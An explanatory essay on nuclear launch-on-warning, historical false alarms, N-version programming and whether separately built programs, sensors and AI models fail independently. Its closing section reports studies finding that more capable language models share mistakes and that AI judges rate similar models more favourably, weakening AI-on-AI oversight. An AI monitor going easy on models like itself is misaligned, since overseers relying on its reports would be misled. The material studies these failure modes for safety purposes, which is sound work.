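Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Some writers call this "launch under attack", and the American military has defined the two terms identically. The United States added the option to its nuclear war plan in the late 1970s.

William Odom, a White House adviser, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to support launch on warning. He also thought the planned targets made little sense, because American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in the 1960s, reportedly said he would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis.

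Defenders of launching on warning replied that without this option, an enemy could hope to destroy the missiles in their silos. Harold Brown, later defence secretary under President Carter, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a quick launch made such an attack risky and unattractive. On this view, the option can deter an attack even if nobody ever uses it. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US government, adds that a president can always wait for more information, but that waiting could sometimes leave the country worse off. A Reagan directive tried to keep the deterrent without the commitment by saying that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would.

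Much of the disagreement is about how many weapons would survive an attack. If an attack could destroy most of them, a country that waited for better evidence might be unable to respond, but the case for launching quickly is much weaker if many would survive. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American land-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also note that an attacker would have emptied many of its own silos, leaving fewer targets for the surviving missiles. This is a strong argument against launching quickly to save the missiles, but it doesn't settle whether the president and the communication links would survive.

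Falcone and colleagues therefore support retired admiral James Winnefeld's proposed policy, "decide under attack". The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Weapons crews would still carry out the order if the president died or lost contact with them.

The delayed order is riskier than the Soviet preliminary command in one respect, because it would go ahead unless someone cancelled it, while the Soviet procedure required further evidence before a launch. An attacker who faked a warning on several systems and then cut communications might be able to cause a launch. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but expect the delay and alternative communication routes to give the president time to cancel. A version that also required confirmed explosions before launch would be safer against false warnings, but it would need a reliable way to deliver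 that confirmation.

### Can two sensors share one AI model?

Computers have processed American warning data since the 1950s. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) describes the existing systems as semi-automated and argues that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) reports that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks needed to manage it. Saltini and colleagues expect one of the main uses to be fusion, in which a model combines data from several sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. They infer this from official statements and other public sources because the details are secret.

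Fusion might let a model recognise a missile from signals too weak for either sensor to identify alone, and the model can keep working if one sensor fails. Hays suggests that clearer warnings could also give leaders more time to talk. But two physically different sensors may then share a processor that can introduce its own errors.

Suppose a satellite channel and a radar channel each wrongly confirm an attack in 1 out of 1,000 harmless events. If their errors are independent, both will do so in only 1 out of a million. But if both channels pass through a program that wrongly reports agreement in 1 out of 10,000 harmless events, the rate of false confirmations rises about a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000, even with the same sensors. These figures are invented, but processing faults did cause American false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

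The older system had a partial defence against this problem. In 1980, the satellites and one set of coastal radars sent data to all four main command posts both directly and through the central warning command, so staff could compare the direct data with the processed version. Staff can't make that comparison if a model gives them only a final verdict. Falcone and colleagues imagine an operator in 2028 who used to check warnings against the raw data but can no longer see that data. The operator may also trust the model too much, because it will correctly report "no attack" almost every day.

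In a 2025 statement quoted by Hays, Strategic Command promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a nuclear decision. Keeping a human in the loop would do little to preserve independent evidence if that person could see only the fused result. Hays wants any new system to keep the indications from independent sensors separate. He also notes that the military certifies its current warning systems through a strict process designed for closed systems, and that nobody has settled how to certify AI or networks that mix military and commercial satellites.

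China has built both infrared satellites and large warning radars, and the US Defense Department says these systems support a plan to retaliate before enemy warheads explode. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably has no rule requiring both sensor types to confirm an attack. They found that Chinese military researchers emphasise speed and the use of machine learning to combine sensor data. This evidence is indirect, since an unpublished rule wouldn't appear in technical journals, and Richter and Tom say outsiders can't judge with high confidence.

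One suggested design would keep the sensors separate. One algorithm would assess only the satellite data and another only the radar data, while any fused result would serve as advice. This would sacrifice some of the speed and sensitivity of fusion to give people two assessments to compare. But separate algorithms could still share errors. Real missile attacks are so rare that developers would have to train both on simulations, and if those simulations used the same wrong intelligence about a new North Korean missile, both algorithms might misread it.

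## What do the records of false nuclear alarms show?

No country has had to detect a real nuclear missile attack, so most of the evidence about how warning systems perform under pressure comes from false alarms. The important details in each case are what failed (a sensor or the shared computers behind the sensors), what contradicted the alarm, and how much had already happened by then.

### How often did warnings need checking?

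The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings, counted the conferences that its warnings led to. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, gave the figures for seven years:

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
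| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Only the events in the last column were close to emergencies. According to Hart and Goldwater, every routine conference between January 1979 and June 1980 followed either a change to a sensor's position or settings or the detection of a real physical event that posed no threat. Duty officers held a conference on a possible threat about every two and a half days on average. Only 6 of these 999 conferences led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers.

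Arguments about accidental war often cite a much larger number. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launching on warning, repeats a claim by the Center for Defense Information that warning systems generated 20,784 false indications of attack from 1977 to 1984, and that more than 5% were serious enough for a second look. This is probably a count of routine conferences. Marsh's column for those conferences adds up to 17,796 for 1977 to 1983, which would leave a plausible 2,988 for 1984, and the conferences on possible threats come to 5.6% of the 17,796. If so, most of the 20,784 were correct detections that nobody mistook for an attack, so they were not near-launches.

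The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in the seven years. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it doesn't show that the system was getting worse.

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) reached a more alarming conclusion from NORAD's data, estimating that under a launch-on-warning policy, about half of long crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. American procedures did not work that way. But Marsh agreed that launching on warning would make accidental war significantly more likely.

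### When the processing failed

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in three countries, and NORAD's own staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

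The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute, officers there had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles, which didn't fit a real attack. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

By then the response had already begun. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown's memo is probably the better evidence because it dates from the same month as the alarm, although he had reason to be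 reassuring.

Data from a software test had passed into the live display, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of funds. After the false alarm, it got a separate test centre that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. The mix-up was the reverse of the one in the shop, where the agent took live data for test data.

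The next serious failure began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and soon afterwards a display at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines.

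Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's assessments into messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff had no display of their outgoing messages, so they couldn't see what the other command posts were receiving.

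Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

Even so, the checking process caused a further response. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference also set off routine precautions, including preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

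Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning came back. Bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, describes a lower-level response. Marsh's count of two such conferences in 1980 is consistent with the memo.

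The explanation may also be incomplete. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had tested the suspected chip and could not make it fail again.

The Soviet Union had a similar problem. According to Podvig, on 13 January 1978 the commander of a warning radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran the radar's live computer in training mode to demonstrate it to a visiting senior Communist Party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. Podvig doesn't say what evidence it used. In March 1979, a Soviet system also treated the track of an American missile, stored for calibration, as a real one. Neither alarm activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

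In all these cases the fault was downstream of the sensors, so it could make them appear to agree. The test scenario of November 1979 was harder to recognise as a false alarm than the random 2s of June 1980 because it was designed to look like an attack. An officer who could see only NORAD's display could not have known that none of it came from the satellites or radars.

The direct data lines solved this problem for all but the northern radars, whose data reached the other command posts only through NORAD. If NORAD's computers had generated false northern radar tracks, the other posts could have compared them with the satellite data but not with the radars' own output.

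The repairs after June 1980 dealt with the shared equipment. NORAD changed the format of its line checks so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and it installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct data under most conditions. Previously, any indication of attack had been enough to alert the bombers.

### When the sensor detected something real

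In other cases, a sensor detected a real object and people or software misread it. In 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. People quickly realised the report was false.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an old rocket body for a missile. This is probably the alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. The Pentagon told Odom that a submarine had launched a missile off the Oregon coast, and he said afterwards that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

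On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. One missile's early flight path suggested it could hit the United States, so officers called a threat assessment conference. Marsh writes that in all six cases that reached this level, the sensor site had no indication of a launch. If the accounts by Hart and Goldwater and by GAO are correct, that can't be right for this launch or the October radar report.

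The best-known case of this kind is the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995. Scientists launched it from northern Norway towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere, and it reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar near Olenegorsk detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from the site before.

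It is unclear how far this alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders and authorising the preliminary command. Podvig doubts that he did. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. There is no account of anyone issuing the preliminary command.

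A second type of sensor would not have corrected this mistake, as with a test launch. RAND warns that a conventional weapon launched on a converted nuclear missile could mislead satellites and radars in the same way. The most useful evidence in 1995 was Norway's notice, which came from people who knew what the rocket was for.

### Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a war?

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellite system had been in official service for only nine months. A computer program reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. The centre's computers automatically passed the alarm to a higher command post.

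Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. According to one published account, a commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

The images provided limited corroboration because they came from the same satellites as the alarm. They were useful because they had not passed through the program that made the mistake. If the satellites' sensors had been at fault, the images might have been wrong too. Radars could have provided more independent evidence, but Soviet radars would not have detected missiles from the United States until much later in their flight.

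Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm. He thought a sudden attack was unlikely, even though relations between the two countries were tense, and he expected any American attack to involve far more missiles. He also knew that the new system was not very reliable.

In the standard account, Petrov's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly often. Podvig found no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to accept it as real, or that the General Staff was considering acting on it. Even if the General Staff had acted, it would at most have sent the preliminary command, which did not launch any missiles.

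Podvig's last point is the strongest. If the usual procedure held, a launch would have required confirmation, normally by nuclear explosions, and there would have been none. His claim that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false is harder to assess. He says that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents exist, so the lack of evidence that generals considered acting is only weak evidence that they didn't. The military also took this incident more seriously than other alarms, since it set up a high-level commission to investigate. Petrov's report helped the command system reach the right conclusion, but the evidence doesn't show that nuclear war would have followed without it.

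### Why did none of these alarms lead to a launch?

Officials and outside critics have disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because starting bomber engines on a false warning is a premature reaction that crews can reverse by switching the engines off.

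Corroboration probably did the most to end the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, because direct sensor data contradicted NORAD's messages within minutes. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, retold a story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that suggests corroboration was needed. Odom phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling the president when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

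This story is second-hand, and its date is in doubt. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits a call at about 3 a.m. On either date, the evidence from the other warning systems arrived just before the president would have heard from an adviser who believed the attack was real.

Context also helped, because in calm times an attack is so unlikely that even a good warning is usually wrong. Suppose a warning is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10 million before the warning, the odds after it are about 1,000 to 1 against an attack. But if a crisis had already raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, the same warning would make the odds about 10 to 1 in favour. These invented figures show why context protects least in a crisis, when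 a mistaken launch is most likely. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that officers might have gone further if political tensions had been serious or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time.

Distrust of the equipment had a similar effect. Soviet operators knew that their warning systems often malfunctioned. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake.

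But distrust can delay the response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion after officers identified the false data of June 1980, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Distrust also tends to fade as equipment improves. Officers who have rarely seen a system make an error may be more likely to believe the next one.

Posture, meaning how a country plans to use its forces, determined what could have happened if leaders had believed an alarm. Soviet procedures protected strongly against a mistaken launch because they postponed launching. American forces could also take precautions without committing to an attack, but by 1979 their war plans allowed them to launch on warning. Bruce Blair argued that this option weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack first. Preventing a mistaken launch therefore depended more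 on corroboration in the American cases than in the Soviet ones, where posture would probably have prevented a launch even if the alarm had fooled everyone for half an hour.

### What the record leaves out

Much of the American record is still secret. Brown's memo of 7 June 1980 mentions a third false alert that spring, on 28 May, but censors removed so much of the memo that it reveals little about what happened. Nobody kept records of false data from computer and communications faults before June 1980, though NORAD's representatives told Senate investigators that such errors might happen two or three times a year. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of its 1985 testimony, notes that false events continued after the repairs.

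Even less is documented about Soviet false alarms. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, but he can't tell whether the Soviet military learned from them. As Yeltsin's story shows, participants may also describe an incident as more dramatic than it was.

There is even less public information about recent decades. Hayes reports that no figures comparable to Marsh's are available for today's system. He cites an estimate that even a quiet shift at the main American satellite-warning base now involves 6 to 20 missiles, and that there may be hundreds in a day during wartime.

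The record also contains no false alarm that led to a nuclear launch, so researchers can't compare alarms that ended safely with ones that didn't. The safe outcomes alone are weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of the six threat assessment conferences in Marsh's table had carried a 40% chance of a mistaken launch, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all six ended safely. What is known about the procedures suggests that the real risk was far lower.

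All six also took place in years without a direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. False warnings did occur during that crisis, some involving NORAD, and they remained almost unknown for many years.

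## Do separately written programs fail independently?

NORAD's false alarms ended when officers compared its messages with data that had arrived by another route. N-version programming applies a similar idea to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Copies of a single program wouldn't help, because they all contain the same mistakes.

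Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed multi-version programming in 1978. It has mostly been used in safety-critical engineering, because each extra version costs about as much to write as the first. Some systems use two versions and no vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Such a system only has to detect that something is wrong, while a voting system also has to pick the right answer.

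### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind voting, that the versions would fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system. Each program read radar data, checked fifteen geometric conditions (such as whether some points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

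Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The reported statistics imply that programs that failed independently would have failed together on about 126, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 10. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had identified all involved students from both universities, so teaching at one of them can't explain these faults.

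The same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so borderline cases came out differently. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet it made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs also sometimes made both fail on the same input. Reading the code is therefore a poor way to judge whether two programs will fail together.

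### The argument over what it meant

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the experiment's programming process casual, the problem too small and the 200 tests inadequate. They argued that better development practice could make programs fail independently. In their own study, six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

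In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults but not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The critics' specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to design their programs differently.

The best evidence on this dispute is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a later study that NASA organised with four universities. Its 20 programs were developed using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, this study also found that the programs did not fail independently. The critics were right that students' small programs differ from industrial software, but they had no measurements showing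 that professionals make fewer shared mistakes.

Voting still removed most failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. Given their individual failure rates, three programs that failed independently would have failed together on about 1, so voting left roughly 40 times as many failures as an engineer who assumed independence would have expected.

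That error matters most when a system must almost never fail. American aviation rules require that critical systems fail no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates.

### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

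Language models have made extra versions cheap, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the 200 screening tests and the million random inputs. (Their summary of the 1986 results has 24 programs failing at least once, but the original table shows 21.)

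They used 23 models inside five coding tools and asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer.

Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs of programs in different languages, or from different coding tools, still failed on exactly the same inputs.

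Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that can hold three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle has the longest side as its diameter. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger, and so reported that the points didn't fit when they did. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake and that it caused them all to fail on the same 419 inputs.

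Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs, taking the majority answer as the group's output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Of the 387 failures, about 157 came from the circle mistake and about 230 from other faults. Voting eliminated almost all of the 230, because the other two programs in a group nearly always outvoted the faulty one. But it only reduced the 157 to 131, because in nearly a third of the groups at least two of the three programs made the circle mistake.

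| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Three programs voting | Three voting, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 702 | about 40 | about 1 |
| AI agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | less than 1 |

Voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students', even though the coincident-failure ratio, 3.7 for the agents and 10 for the students, suggests that the agents' programs were closer to independent. The ratio counts the inputs on which at least two programs fail, but the result of a vote depends on how many fail together. The circle mistake affected more than a third of the agents' programs at once, while no more than eight of the students' 27 programs failed on any one input.

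For an irreversible action, it may be better to act only when all three programs agree. All three had the circle mistake in only about 5% of the groups, so the average number of inputs on which the group as a whole was wrong would fall from 131 to about 20. But the system would stop on about 1,000 inputs in a million because the programs disagreed.

### Is a vote better than the best program?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) published a larger study a month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with less encouraging results. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how often the rest passed every test for their problem.

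The average score was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for three programs voting and 0.91 for five. Voting achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98.

The choice of models mattered most. Voting among three programs achieved 44% of the possible improvement when they came from different models, but 27% when they all came from one. Using different languages helped less, raising the figure from 37% to 44%. Varying the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Groups of programs from two weak models sometimes did worse as more programs were added.

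Some apparent variety in the failures was also superficial. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same basic error. They relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

The two studies compare voting with different alternatives, which is why they seem to disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Ron and colleagues compared a vote among three programs with a single program picked at random, and voting is good at protecting against an unlucky pick. Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting beat the average program, but their discouraging result comes from comparing it with the best model. Voting could not have beaten the best of the missile-defence programs either, because 27 of them, including all eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's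 Codex, never failed.

The case for voting depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which program is best. The 200 screening tests were not enough to identify it, because a program with the circle mistake had about a 92% chance of passing them. A developer with no better information would do well to let several programs vote. A developer who has measured the models on many similar problems should probably use the strongest model, and add others only if tests show that they catch its mistakes.

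Ron and colleagues used only one specification and one program from each combination of model, tool and language. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time, and found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. The exact percentages may not hold for newer systems, but studies have now found shared failures across different programmers, languages and problems.

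### When the instructions are unclear

Separately written programs can share mistakes even when the specification is clear. The smallest-circle condition was hard but not vague, and Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with precise instructions. Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, and they believed none of the shared faults came from its wording.

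Ron and colleagues did find one clause in the specification, though, that left unclear whether programs should measure the inside or outside angle formed by three points. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison function allowed for small errors, so borderline cases came out differently. Programs from one Gemini model used the outside angle and the reference program used the inside one, so the experiment counted the Gemini programs as wrong. Writing more programs can't settle which angle the specification's writer meant. As Ghanem notes, checking work against a specification can't catch an error in the specification itself.

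In the shop, the developer's request to delete old test databases is the specification. "Old" could mean created before this year or unused for a month. If three agents all assume the first meaning, they will agree on what to delete, even if the developer meant the second. Disagreement would be more useful, because it would show that the request is ambiguous and that someone should ask the developer.

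Another approach is to write more than one specification. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which the researchers wrote two specifications independently and found mistakes by comparing them before any programming began. In another project the programmers worked from specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so that person's misunderstandings could have appeared in each.

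### When two frozen sensors outvote a working one

Voting among sensors can fail in the same way. Airbus A320-family aircraft have three vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers lower the nose before that happens.

On 5 November 2014, an A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, vanes 1 and 2 froze at nearly the same angle within about ten minutes of take-off. The computers compared all three readings with their average to find faulty units, but used only units 1 and 2 to control the aircraft as long as both passed this test.

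The frozen reading was harmless at first, but the largest angle the computers allow shrinks as the aircraft speeds up. Once that limit had dropped below the frozen reading and the co-pilot had disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the commander levelled it by pulling hard on the control stick. During the descent, the computers rejected unit 3 because it disagreed with the other two, although *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* confirms that unit 3's vane was not frozen.

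The fault display then misled the technicians on the ground. It showed a failure message for sensor 3, so they suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at the sensor readings, suspected that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen, and suggested switching off one or both of their units. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers stopped pushing the nose down, and the aircraft landed safely.

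Six years earlier, two frozen vanes had led to the opposite error. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' final report describes how an A320 crashed off Perpignan on 27 November 2008. Workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering its vane sensors, and water inside two of them froze in flight. The pilots then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test its stall protection, which never activated because the frozen vanes still showed a normal angle. The working vane triggered a stall warning, but the pilots lost control and all seven people on board died. The investigators also blamed the low altitude of the test and the crew's lack of training for such flights.

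In the 2014 incident, checking whether each reading changed with the aircraft's movements might have exposed the fault in vanes 1 and 2 without relying on a majority. The two frozen readings agreed with each other, but they stayed the same for about an hour and a half, through a turn, a dive and a long cruise, during which a real angle of attack would have varied.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, later ordered airlines to replace sensors in *AD 2015-0087* (2015). Voting had offered no protection in an earlier case, described in *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012), when every angle-of-attack sensor on an Airbus A330 became blocked during a climb. EASA suspected that the cone-shaped plates fitted to the sensors were responsible.

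## How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

When coding agents wrote the missile-defence program, more than a third of the accepted versions contained the same geometry mistake. That result comes from a single specification, and reviewing a deletion is closer to answering a question, such as whether the evidence shows that orders_2 is a test copy, than to writing a program. AI models have answered millions of test questions, so researchers can compare the mistakes of hundreds of models.

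### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard from the model-sharing company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

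When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

Random picking is too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracted 70% of wrong answers and the other two attracted 15% each, two unrelated models would match on about 54% of the questions they both missed. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the way people write questions. The shop is still at risk, because its checkers could fall for the same convincing record.

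Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures. The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they make different mistakes. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

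Accurate models also agree simply because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

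Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option, averaged over all the questions. It uses the probabilities that each model gives to every option, so two models that are torn between the same two options don't count as opposites because they lean slightly different ways. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has n options, then:

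chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42.

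Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

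### Why would better models make more similar mistakes?

AI models may make the same mistakes for several plausible reasons, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that models share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same internet text, fine-tune them on similar human feedback and build them on the same basic architecture. Models may also pick up mistakes that people already make. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' average biases on five topics closely matched those of later models, but five topics are too few to support a confident conclusion.

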